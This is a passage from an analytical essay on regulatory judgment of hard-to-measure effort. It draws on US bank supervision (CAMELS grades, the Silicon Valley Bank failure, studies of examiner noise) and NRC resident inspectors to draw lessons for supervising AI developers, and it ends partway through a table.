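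One possible next step is a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that typically covers several weaknesses and often restricts the bank until it fixes them. Formal actions, such as written agreements and cease-and-desist orders, have legal force. A bank that breaks one can be fined or forced to limit its growth or sell assets. Supervisors may skip steps if the problem is serious enough. The table shows, to the nearest ten, how many actions the New York Fed took between January 2011 and November 2014 against the largest institutions it supervised.

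| Action | Usually public? | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | No | 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding, or similar confidential agreement | No | 20 |
| Formal enforcement action | Yes | 20 |

The counts look like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with about 97% of the actions in the two mildest categories. About a dozen institutions received these actions, so each had well over 100 findings to deal with in four years. The MRAs that banks resolved took 1.4 years on average, and about half were still open at the end of the period. Before closing an MRA, supervisors check the bank's changes and assess whether they will last.

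### The management grade

Examiners also summarize their findings in grades, usually once a year. The CAMELS system grades a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve defines 1 as strong, 2 as satisfactory, 3 as less than satisfactory, 4 as deficient and 5 as critically deficient. Examiners judge how much each component should count toward the composite grade instead of averaging them. Large holding companies, which own banks and other financial firms, receive separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

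Examiners can base much of a capital or earnings grade on the bank's accounts. To grade management, they have to judge whether directors oversee executives effectively, whether risk managers have enough authority and resources, and whether internal auditors challenge what they are told. Most of this is hard to quantify, so the management grade comes closest to a grade for unmeasured effort. An AI supervisor would have to make a similar judgment about a developer's investigations. The grade is coarse, though, because it reduces a year of work by many people to one number.

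### What a grade changes

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo describes the consequences of a low grade. The bank pays higher premiums for deposit insurance and must seek approval before changing its directors or senior managers. Its supervisors expect a plan for improvement and may take enforcement action.

A low grade also limits expansion. A banking group may own an investment bank only if its banks are "well managed", which the law defines as having a composite grade of 1 or 2 and, where examiners give one, a satisfactory management grade. Regulators can also refuse a merger if they doubt the bank's "managerial resources". Tarullo observes that banks may address supervisors' concerns much more diligently when they have a merger to propose, since mergers are often urgent.

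Grades also affect borrowing from the central bank. Banks with a composite grade of 1 to 3 have generally qualified for the Federal Reserve's ordinary short-term loans. Weaker banks usually have to use a second type of loan, which costs more and carries tighter restrictions.

None of these consequences requires a court to measure how hard a bank's auditors worked. To decide whether the bank owes a higher premium, a court would only need to know its grade. These consequences are also more credible than a promise of relief, because a premium follows from the grade without another decision.

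Examiners are still tempted to relent, because they choose the grade. Several of the consequences begin at a grade of 3, so an examiner considering a 3 knows that it will be expensive for the bank and that the bank will probably resist.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls its approach "judgement-based". Its supervisors judge how close a bank is to failure and place it in one of five stages, supervising it more intensively as the risk increases. They can also require a bank with significantly weak governance or risk management to hold extra capital. This arguably attaches a financial consequence to unmeasured effort more directly than the US system of premiums and permissions does.

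### Confidentiality and its cost

US supervisors keep grades, MRAs and most informal agreements secret. They rely heavily on banks' confidential information, as Liberty Street Economics notes, and employees would probably speak less freely if their answers might become public. Publishing a poor grade could also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the failure examiners were trying to prevent.

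Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether examiners judge well. Conti-Brown and Vanatta write in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025) that supervisors have long used the discretion Congress gave them mostly in secret and with few restrictions. A bank can't easily check whether its competitors received the same grade for similar work, and the public usually learns about supervision only after a bank fails. Since 1991, the law has required an official investigation when a failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, but Tarullo points out that nearly all of these investigations have been about small banks.

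Successes are equally hard to verify. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and other industries in 2024, banks kept operating largely as normal. Hsu partly credits years of pressure from supervisors, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

Internal oversight can also miss problems. Federal Reserve staff in Washington grade the supervisory work of each regional Reserve Bank every year. From 2019 to 2022 they rated the San Francisco Fed's programmes "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they praised the team that supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the following March. The same staff take part in the decisions they later assess, and the Federal Reserve has since acknowledged that this creates a potential conflict.

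### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology and life sciences companies. Its holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise.

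The Federal Reserve took the unusual step of releasing many of its confidential files on the bank. Staff warn in the *Preface* (2023) to its review that they wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. The case also can't show how many other banks supervision saved, which is a question for statistical studies.

From 2017 to 2021, examiners gave SVB a composite grade of 2, a management grade of 2 and a liquidity grade of 1. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, reports both these grades and the examiners' letters, which were more critical. In 2019, examiners wrote that the bank still needed "significant efforts" to bring its risk management into line with guidance. In 2020 they found that its risk managers lacked authority, tools and resources, and in 2021 they called management reactive.

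The management grade stayed at 2 each time. The review concluded that in 2021 examiners kept it there because the bank was performing well financially and its weak risk management had not yet caused harm. They had seen the unmeasured weakness but let profits, which CAMELS grades separately, make up for it. In the multitask example, this amounts to setting d close to zero.

SVB grew past $100 billion in assets in 2021, and a larger, more experienced team took over its supervision. Before then, one examiner had typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and investments together. The team began examining liquidity that August. It found that SVB's stress test, which estimates whether a bank could survive a sudden loss of funding, relied on unsuitable comparisons with other banks and assumed that a crisis would develop gradually. In November the team issued six findings, two of them urgent.

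The team also considered lowering the holding company's governance grade that autumn. The team and more senior staff decided to wait, because the previous team had given a satisfactory grade only months earlier and a downgrade seemed to need more evidence. An examination in early 2022 provided that evidence, and on May 31 examiners issued urgent findings that the board's oversight was inadequate, that the risk-management programme was ineffective and that internal auditors did not challenge managers enough.

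On August 17, 2022, examiners lowered SVB's management and composite grades to 3 and its liquidity grade from 1 to 2. They also rated the holding company's governance deficient, which created a presumption that they would take informal enforcement action. Officials began drafting a memorandum of understanding but were still revising it when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

SVB's position deteriorated in the meantime. Its own stress test showed a 30-day shortfall of about $18 billion at the end of August. In October, managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the amount the bank appeared to need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in a horizontal review in 2023. On December 1 they told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession.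 In January 2023, staff expected to lower SVB's market-risk grade as well, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. Regulators closed SVB on March 10.

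### Slow action or misplaced attention?

One reading is that examiners judged Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) correctly but did not act effectively on that judgment. The Federal Reserve (2023) said when it announced the results of its review that supervisors had not done enough about the vulnerabilities they identified. The new supervisory team had serious doubts about SVB's management about 16 months before the bank failed, which should have been enough time to act.

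Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff warned SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. A bank has less reason to believe a warning when supervisors have dropped an earlier one. Supervisors were also short of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%.

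But the examiners were right mainly about management. In August 2022 they still described SVB's liquidity as sufficient, and they and their superiors agreed the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat. Tarullo argues they concentrated on how SVB managed its liquidity risk and paid too little attention to its actual liquidity. Nothing in the released files suggests they understood how badly rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the Fed's internal watchdog, likewise concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risks from rising rates.

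Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that examiners had neither prioritized their matters requiring attention (MRAs) nor aimed them at the risks that led to the failure. Newell also criticized the grades as highly subjective and often unrelated to the bank's real risks.

The institute's members would benefit from limits on supervisors' discretion, but SVB's open findings support the first complaint. The bank had 31 when it failed, 12 of them urgent. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security. Only one was about interest-rate risk, and examiners did not issue it until November 2022. The complaint about subjectivity is less convincing. The management grade, probably the most subjective of the six, was one of the few that examiners lowered, while they left the liquidity grade at satisfactory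 despite the bank's own figures.

Much of the evidence about SVB's interest-rate risk was hard information. The bank used a standard measure of how rate changes would affect the value of its assets minus its liabilities, and the results had breached its own limits for years. In April 2022, managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which improved the results without removing any risk. Examiners also face a multitask problem, because time spent assessing governance leaves less time for the bond portfolio. An AI supervisor that focused on a developer's safety culture could similarly overlook a bad test result.

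SVB's managers also seem to have treated the findings as a target. The Federal Reserve concluded from internal papers dated August 2022 that the bank seemed focused on complying with new rules and answering supervisors' findings instead of managing its risks. Managers responded to criticism, for instance by hiring risk officers with experience at large banks. Examiners sometimes gave them credit for such progress even though the bank still fell short of the required standard.

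## Do supervisors' judgments carry information and change behaviour?

Because one bank failure can't show whether examiners usually judge well, economists have studied the confidential grades of thousands of US banks. They test whether the grades contain information that the accounts lack and whether banks behave differently because of them. The two effects are hard to separate, because a harsh grade may correctly predict trouble but also pushes the bank to prevent it. If the bank then recovers, the examiner may have been wrong, or may have been right and prompted the bank to fix its problems. The most convincing studies separate the effects by using differences between examiners that are unrelated to the bank.

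### The luck of the draw

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, used the rotation of examiners among state-chartered banks. Federal and state agencies take turns examining these banks, and the lead examiner changes from one examination to the next. The data cover about 13,000 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020, but exclude the very largest banks, which have no regular rotation.

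The researchers first predicted each bank's overall CAMELS grade from its accounts, its state and the date. They call the gap between the actual grade and this prediction "discretion". It mixes soft information about the bank with the examiner's personal way of reading the evidence. Examiners rotate between banks, which helps separate the two, because within one state and quarter no examiner should keep drawing banks with unusually bad hidden problems. If one examiner's grades are still consistently harsher than the accounts imply, the examiner is the likely reason. As a check, they confirmed that an examiner's harshness at other banks did not predict the current bank's accounts or how its existing loans performed in the next quarter.

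Examiners differed substantially. After a correction for the small number of examinations per examiner, the standard deviation of their harshness was 0.135 grade points, compared with 0.66 for all grades. Because grades are whole numbers, even a slight tendency toward harshness or leniency can move a bank across an important threshold. In simulations, a bank that would otherwise receive a 2 had, at each examination, a 4.2% chance of an unsatisfactory grade (3 or worse) and a 5% chance of a 1 because of the examiner it drew. By comparison, 7.9% of banks with a 2 receive a 3 or worse at their next examination for any reason. If the draws are independent, a bank that deserves a 2 every time has about a one in three chance of at least one unsatisfactory grade in ten examinations.

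This kind of disagreement among professionals who judge equivalent cases is called noise, and stable differences in harshness are only part of it. The same examiner may also judge similar banks differently from one month to the next, which an average hides. A more direct test compares the separate reports that a state and a federal agency wrote after examining the same bank at the same time. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (Repullo, 2025), which discusses a later version of the study, reports that the agencies' overall grades differed in 28% of these cases and their management grades in 31%. If two examiners assigned grades at random in the proportions found in the full sample, they would disagree about 56% of the time, so real examiners disagree about half as often as chance would produce. The sample is small and may be unusual. Some of the disagreement is also predictable,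 because federal examiners are stricter on average.

### How banks respond to a harsher examiner

Agarwal and colleagues used the same rotation to estimate how grades affect banks. They isolated the part of a bank's grade that came from which lead examiner it happened to get, based on how harsh that examiner had been at other banks. Banks that got harsher examiners had more capital and slower loan growth a year later. When the estimates are scaled up to a full grade point, a worse grade raised the capital ratio by 1.79 percentage points and cut annual loan growth by 9.68 points. The effects were about as large two and three years later, though less certain. The bank's next grade was 0.6 points better.

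The paper gives the rise in capital as 24% of the sample median. Another of its results equates 0.37 percentage points with 3% of the median, which implies a median of about 12% and a rise nearer 15% of it. The size is an extrapolation in any case, because few examiners differ by close to a full point, but the direction is much more certain. Banks bear real costs to improve a grade, so the reward from judgment (d in the multitask example) is not zero.

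Noise in examiners' judgments also does harm, because a bank that draws a harsh examiner may lend less for years because of the examiner rather than its own condition. Banks also seem to prepare for unpredictable examiners. Where grades in a state had recently differed more from what the accounts implied, banks held a little more capital and expanded their lending more slowly. This evidence is weaker, because states and periods differ in other ways that the researchers could not fully control for.

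Buch (2025), who chairs the European Central Bank (ECB) board that supervises the euro area's largest banks, argues in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru* that this caution may be good for society. But the caution may come from fear of a mistaken verdict, as in Repullo's model. That fear gives a firm a reason to build up a buffer, but not necessarily to do better work. Caution of this kind is a poor substitute for the unmeasured effort that a regulator wants to increase.

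### The weight on management

Agarwal and colleagues also asked why trained professionals disagree. They compared the overall grades with the six components to estimate how much each component counted. Management had 49% of the weight, assets 15%, capital 12% and earnings 11%. Liquidity and sensitivity to market risk made up the rest. After the 2008 financial crisis, the weight on management rose to 56%.

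A bank's accounts explain much less of its management grade than of its asset or earnings grade. Management, the component examiners weight most heavily, is therefore one of those that leave them the most room to differ. Examiners also weight the components differently, so two who agreed on all six could still give different overall grades. The weight on management was 37% higher in the quarter of examinations with the harshest grades relative to the accounts than in the most lenient quarter.

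The researchers connect this emphasis to psychological evidence that people trust face-to-face impressions too much. But examiners may have a good reason for it, since Buch points out that weak governance and poor business models are often the root cause of a bank's distress. Which explanation is better depends on whether the judgments predict anything.

### Examiners against algorithms

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether examiners' judgments predict how loans perform, separately from whether they influence it. They looked at loans that a bank had made before the examination, because a grade can do little to change how those loans perform in the following quarter. When an examiner had been harsher than the accounts implied, more of the loans went bad. The bank's next grade also tended to be worse, even though the effect of a harsh grade itself is to improve the next one. Examiners evidently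 noticed something that the accounts did not yet show.

The actual grades also forecast these changes better than a simple formula based on the accounts. This goes against a tradition of psychological research, begun by Paul Meehl in the 1950s, in which simple formulas usually outperformed experts. But the formula was a weak benchmark because it estimated the grade that an average examiner would give. A stronger one would have been trained to forecast loan losses directly. The researchers left advanced machine learning out of this version because they thought the technology was improving too fast for the result to last.

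Their revised paper, *Weighted Noise*, includes that comparison and reaches a different result. Machine-learning models outperform examiners' grades in narrow forecasting tasks, but they do not reproduce those grades. This failure is hard to interpret because examiners may consider risks that a narrow forecast leaves out, or their grades may contain noise that no model could learn.

For a regulator, whether supervisors' judgments carry information matters more than whether they change behaviour. An algorithm is probably the better forecaster when the outcome is measurable and there are thousands of past cases to learn from. The case for judgment is therefore strongest where there is no recorded outcome to train an algorithm on. Unmeasured safety effort is such a case, but the lack of a recorded outcome also makes the supervisor's judgment hard to check.

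### Moderate limits on discretion

Regulators can also restrict judgment without replacing it. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated each bank's overall grade from the examiner's component grades, using the fixed weights that best predicted the bank's next overall grade. This reduced the weight on management from about half to 29%. The new grade predicted changes in loan performance slightly better than the examiner's actual grade. The actual grade better predicted the bank's next grade, but that may be partly because the next examiner starts from the last one's conclusion.

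The researchers also found that examiners who strayed furthest from the accounts predicted trouble no better than their colleagues, and concluded that a lot of discretion adds noise without adding information. Repullo thinks they should soften this conclusion because the difference between the groups is only marginally significant. A deeper objection is that soft information is itself an imperfect signal, so even an unbiased examiner who uses it will sometimes be wrong, and researchers cannot cleanly divide a grade into information and noise. Together, the two results weakly support moderate limits on discretion.

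The ECB already sets such limits, an approach Buch calls constrained judgement. A computer produces a score from the data a bank reports. Supervisors may then move the score up or down within a set range, and a separate unit compares the results with those of similar banks. Buch describes forthcoming ECB research in which supervisors often adjusted the scores, and responded similarly to the same warning signs, such as rising bad loans. That suggests less noise than in the US, though supervisors who agree can still make the same mistake.

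US regulators are moving in a similar direction. In May 2026 they proposed to stop giving management "special consideration" in the overall grade, according to *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The proposal would also base grades more on material financial risks than on concerns about policies, procedures and documentation. The official announcement from the credit union regulator, NCUA (2026), quotes Michelle Bowman, chair of the regulators' joint council, on a shift towards "quantitative factors" and predictability.

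The reweighting result gives this proposal some support if a grade is meant to predict next quarter's bad loans. But the management grade is also the closest to a grade for unmeasured effort, and poor management may take years to cause a loss, or may never cause one that anybody traces to it. In a test based on next quarter's loans, a correct judgment about such a weakness would look like noise. The ECB's approach has a related drawback, because the starting score has to come from metrics and a narrow range for adjustment therefore also limits how much a firm can gain from work that the metrics miss.

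### Private information in the grades

If examiners add information, their grades should depart most from the public evidence when they have the best access to the bank. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. It predicted each company's grade from its previous grade, its accounts and, where possible, its share price. These predictions explained 70% to 80% of the variation in grades.

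Actual grades differed from the prediction by 0.219 points on average. The gap was 0.027 points smaller when examiners worked off site and 0.033 points smaller when their office was more than 50 miles from the bank. It was also 0.042 points smaller for companies with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders already know more. These patterns are consistent with examiners learning from direct contact. The effect of distance held when the researchers compared examinations of the same bank by different examiners, but the effect of working off site weakened.

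The differences are small, though, and a bigger gap is not necessarily more accurate. An examiner who spends a week at a bank may learn about a hidden weakness, or may be swayed by a confident chief executive. To show that the gaps contain information, Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at what the companies did next. A grade one point harsher than predicted preceded a 5.9% reduction in assets and a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the main capital ratio. A grade one point more lenient than predicted preceded an increase in bad loans equal to 0.1% of assets, compared with an average level of 1.3%. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for each examiner's usual harshness.

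The response to harsh grades mainly confirms that banks react to their supervisors. The result for lenient grades seems to count against the examiners. If examiners had been lenient because they had reassuring information about a bank, its bad loans should have fallen. Either the lenient grade encouraged the bank to take more risk, or the examiner was wrong and the prediction was more accurate.

Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, who discussed the paper at a conference in February 2026, pointed out that the gap between the actual and predicted grade also includes random error and the effect of anything the researchers left out of their model. The gap is also an imperfect measure of what supervision adds to public knowledge. The prediction relies heavily on the previous grade, which is confidential, so it already includes what earlier examiners learned in private.

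The study also found that grades shifted over time, from an average of 0.28 points more lenient than predicted at the low point during the global financial crisis to 0.08 points harsher in 2014. These swings are larger than the typical difference between individual examiners in the rotation study. Some of the movement may come from fitting one model to very different years. If the swings are real, rotating examiners would not reveal them, because all examiners' standards move together.

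### Federal and state examiners

Agencies can have persistent standards of their own, too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the grades given by federal and state examiners who took turns examining the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in the grades for management. The schedule was fixed in advance, so it is very unlikely that federal examiners happened to arrive whenever a bank was in trouble.

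Both agencies apply the same grading system, so the difference comes from the agencies. The study attributes it mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to their smaller budgets and less skilled staff. State examiners were especially lenient when local conditions were poor. In states where the gap was wider, more banks failed and the failures cost more. States differ in many other ways, so this last comparison is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lenient examiners simply knew their banks better.

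The schedule also served as a natural experiment for Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), who used it in *Supervising Failing Banks* to study how strict supervision affects banks in a crisis. They first checked whether grades predict failure. The table shows how examiners graded commercial banks between 2000 and 2023.

| Banks | Overall grade of 1 or 2 | Grade of 3 | Grade of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
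| All banks | 89% | 7% | 3% |
| Within five years of failure | 52% | 12% | 37% |
| Within one year of failure | 7% | 6% | 87% |

In the year before a bank failed, examiners nearly always knew it was in serious trouble. Their grades can identify about 75% of the banks that will fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the others. The grades are less useful for predicting failures further ahead. About half of the grades in the five years before failure were satisfactory, and over longer periods simple financial ratios predicted failure better than the grades.

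Tomy calls prediction one year ahead a low bar, and notes that an old accounting formula, the Altman Z-score, predicts bankruptcy with 95% accuracy over the same period. Supervisors might also wait to give a 5 until everyone can see that the bank will fail. They also largely decide when a bank fails, so a 5 is partly a forecast of their own actions. All but 28 of the 557 bank failures since 2000 happened on a Friday, the day the deposit insurer prefers to close banks.

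Examiners deserve more credit for improving the accounts. Correia and colleagues compared banks' original financial reports with later corrections and found that corrections became much more common just after an examination. A bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its equity downwards in the quarter after an examination and a 3% chance of revising it upwards. In the five years before failure, the typical bank's equity fell by about 9% of its assets, and about 4 percentage points of that came through corrections. The hard information used to train algorithms is therefore partly the examiners' work, and a regulator that replaced its examiners with an algorithm might make the algorithm's data worse.

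### Strict supervision in a crisis

Correia and colleagues ran a natural experiment on banks that alternated between state and federal examinations before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. If the state had done a bank's last examination, the bank was due for a stricter federal one early in the crisis, whatever its condition. Early attention also tended to last, because overstretched supervisors concentrated on the banks they had already identified as troubled.

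Banks with stricter supervisors recognized more of their losses and paid lower dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, a large effect given the average of 3.4%. Supervisors usually decide when to close a bank, and the strict ones closed banks that lenient ones would have let continue, so the higher failure rate does not mean that strict supervision ruined healthy banks.

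Those closures came about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as around 9% relative to assets, compared with an average loss of 23% of assets. This could mean a saving of 9 cents per dollar of assets or of about 2 cents, which is 9% of the average loss. Part of the saving may also arise because a strict supervisor probably closes some banks that are in better shape. But the strictly supervised banks also cut jobs and branches and lent less, including in types of lending where losses were low.

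The experiment covers only banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and Tomy points out that it shows the effect of stricter supervision, not whether supervisors judge well. A rule that made every bank recognize losses sooner might have had some of the same benefits without any examiner's judgment. The study is therefore better evidence that supervisors can get banks to act on their judgments than that those judgments are accurate.

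### More supervision and less

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, so a bank that is the largest in its district is supervised more closely than a similar bank that is only average in size for its district. The banks with more attention had safer loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is some of the most favourable evidence for supervision, although being a district's largest bank may bring other advantages.

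Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a reduction in supervision in the 1980s, when a regional supervisor of US savings institutions moved its office and lost many of its experienced staff. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks, and more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with the institutions' condition, so the reduction in supervision is a likely cause.

Granja and Leuz (2024) studied the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency for savings institutions, which moved those institutions to other supervisors. According to Correia and colleagues, Granja and Leuz found that supervision can prompt banks to correct weak management and poor lending practices, and that lending then increased. By contrast, lending fell under strict supervision during the crisis. One possible reason is that a bank under less immediate pressure has time to fix its procedures,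 whereas a bank short of capital in a crisis can satisfy its supervisor most quickly by lending less.

Of the three banking studies, this one comes closest to showing an improvement in work that is hard to measure. But none of them isolates the effect of judgment, because more supervision also means more checks on compliance with fixed rules, and those checks might account for part of the benefit.

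### A randomized test in Gujarat

An experiment outside banking more directly compared inspections with and without discretion. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator normally chose which factories to inspect. For the experiment, it made extra inspections at factories that the researchers had picked at random.

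The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. They also found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself, which suggests that officials already had a good idea of where the worst problems were. Using a model of the regulator's decisions built from these results, the researchers estimated that its chosen inspections reduced pollution considerably more than the same number of random ones would have. The first two results are strong because the extra inspections were assigned at random. The third also depends on the model, because the experiment did not randomly remove the regulator's power to choose.

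Officials in Gujarat used judgment to decide which plants to inspect, and instruments then measured the plants' chimney emissions. Choosing where to inspect is a narrower task than judging how hard a firm has tried, and it is a less risky use of discretion because the measurement soon corrects a bad guess. A supervisor of AI developers could use judgment in the same way, for example to choose which of a developer's models need extra tests, but that would not reward safety work that the tests miss.

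### Effort without a measured result

Researchers could test the accuracy of all these judgments because somebody eventually measured a result, such as a late loan, a failed bank or a factory's emissions. Without it, they could not have told a perceptive examiner from a prejudiced one. Much of the effort that matters for AI safety produces no result that anyone can measure. If a team investigates an anomaly for three weeks and no accident follows, the investigation may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger.

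The banking evidence still makes it more likely that an informed outsider can judge safety effort that cannot be measured. What examiners learned from meetings and internal documents predicted later loan performance, and some of that skill may carry over to judgments that cannot be checked against later outcomes. But loans default every year and hundreds of banks have failed, so banking agencies have had many chances to learn which of their examiners' impressions to trust. A supervisor who never finds out which judgments were right could be just as confident but much less accurate.

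The evidence on behaviour is even less informative about unmeasured effort. After a harsh grade, banks raised capital, slowed their lending or paid lower dividends, all of which are measurable. Management carries about half the weight in the overall grade, but a bank can improve that grade by adding capital instead of managing itself better. The rotation study shows that the next grade improved, but it doesn't show that the managers improved. In the multitask example, a firm could therefore earn part of d through measured effort. A developer that received poor marks for its investigations might likewise respond by running more evaluations.

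A regulator can measure the noise in supervisors' judgments without knowing the right answer, by having two supervisors independently score the same developers. Suppose their scores have a correlation of ρ. If both supervisors are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated to the developers' true effort, neither one's scores can correlate with true effort at more than √ρ. A correlation of 0.5 between the supervisors therefore limits each one's correlation with true effort to about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.25 limits it to 0.5. The actual figure may be lower, because two supervisors who are impressed by the same polished presentation can agree closely and both be wrong.

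## What do resident inspectors at nuclear plants add?

Nuclear regulators also have to judge safety work whose results they may never see, because serious reactor accidents are very rare. They have more to measure than an AI regulator would, including equipment failures and emergency shutdowns. But much of a plant's safety depends on whether its staff follow up on small faults before those faults cause harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating plant, where they can watch that work every day.

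The NRC has tried two ways of using what its inspectors see. From 1980 it graded plants largely on its officials' opinions. In 2000 it replaced those grades with a more rule-bound system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which it is now cutting back.

### Watching the work

*NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports that the NRC's predecessor tested the idea of resident inspectors between 1974 and 1976, and that the NRC had 20 of them by 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The emergency at first slowed the programme by diverting staff, and NRC records show only 40 inspectors on site that September against a goal of 49. The programme then grew quickly, and by 1981 every operating plant had at least one resident inspector.

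The action plan that followed the accident called for more direct observation and less paperwork. The NRC's *Task I.B.2* records that inspectors were to watch routine maintenance for mistakes such as the wrong lubricant or a badly tightened valve, and to look behind electrical panels for unauthorized bypasses. A maintenance log may look the same whether or not the technician used the right lubricant, so an inspector has to watch the work to find out.

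Today each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and sites with three reactors generally have three. The NRC describes their daily work as visiting the control room, reading operators' logs, watching tests and repairs, and asking employees whether they have safety concerns. They also read the plant's records of its own faults to see whether staff found the cause and fixed it. An AI supervisor would do something similar when checking how a developer handled a strange test result.

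Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from socializing with the plant's employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. To help keep them objective, it limits them to seven years at one plant.

Two people can't be expert in everything a reactor contains, so residents depend on specialists elsewhere in the agency. Lochbaum reports a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general in which only 52% of residents felt they received timely, high-quality technical support. Vacancies are another weakness. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although this was better than in earlier years (Aird 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*).

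### Grades based on opinion

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC gave plants letter grades, and the lowest was a C, for acceptable performance. Three Mile Island had received B's, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. In 1980 the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), a more elaborate review of each plant every year or two.

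A SALP board usually included senior regional managers, the plant's senior resident inspector and officials from headquarters. They discussed areas such as operations and maintenance, then voted on a grade for each, from 1 (high performance) to 3 (minimally acceptable). The regional administrator could change the report before publishing it. The NRC could inspect a plant less often if its grades were good and more often if they were poor. The reports also affected utilities' financial ratings and, to varying extents, the prices that state regulators let them charge, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Review of NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program (SALP)* (1989).

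The inspector general examined three regions and thought the programme useful overall, but found that they ran it differently. SALP still had no failing grade, so each region had its own way of rating plants that had shut down for poor performance. When outsiders compared grades across regions, some of the differences they saw came from how the regions graded.

A review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, was more damaging. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) looked at three plants (Millstone, Salem and Cooper) where serious faults had persisted for years with the NRC's knowledge. The NRC had a Watch List of plants that needed closer attention, but no precise criteria for adding them. Salem joined the list only after its owner had shut it down, and Cooper never did. The consultants Arthur Andersen found ten unlisted plants with safety indicators similar to those of listed plants,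 and called the listing process highly subjective.

Besides inconsistent judgment, another problem was that managers could overrule an inspector who had judged correctly. In 1993, workers at Millstone tried about 30 times over 74 days to seal a leaking high-pressure steam line while the reactor kept running. An inspector who worked there told GAO that the senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled the recommendation because they saw no regulatory basis for it. The attempts eventually made the leak worse and forced the reactor to shut down. The NRC's former head of operations told GAO that the agency should have ordered an immediate shutdown.

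The NRC was also slow because it trusted promises. Managers at the three plants repeatedly announced improvement plans or replaced executives, and officials then waited to see whether the changes worked. At Millstone this could take a year or two each time. Although the system relied heavily on opinion, inspectors did not assess the quality of a plant's management, which the NRC and the industry agreed was critical to safety. The NRC had removed such assessments from its inspection guidance in the early 1990s, and officials told GAO that they lacked the skills to make them.

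In early 1997 the commissioners told their staff to develop objective standards and to reconsider whether plants needed numerical grades. The staff's response, NRC (1997), proposed the agency's first review of all its assessment methods together. The Reactor Oversight Process replaced those methods in April 2000. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, calls the new process "less imperfect" than SALP, which had made it easy to pick examples that supported an existing opinion.

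### Grading by risk

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process uses performance indicators and inspectors' findings as evidence. Plants report the indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, every three months, and the agency compares them with fixed thresholds. The findings describe what the plant did wrong.

Suppose a resident inspector discovers that a backup pump would not have started because staff misread a test. The inspector first decides whether the mistake is "more than minor". Analysts then estimate how much it increased the risk of an accident, and the result is given as a colour. The table shows each colour's official meaning, from the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), and the usual risk thresholds for equipment that protects the reactor core. The last column shows where a single result of each colour places a plant in the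 Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to decide its response.

| Colour | Safety significance | Added yearly chance of core damage | Action Matrix column |
|---|---|---|---|
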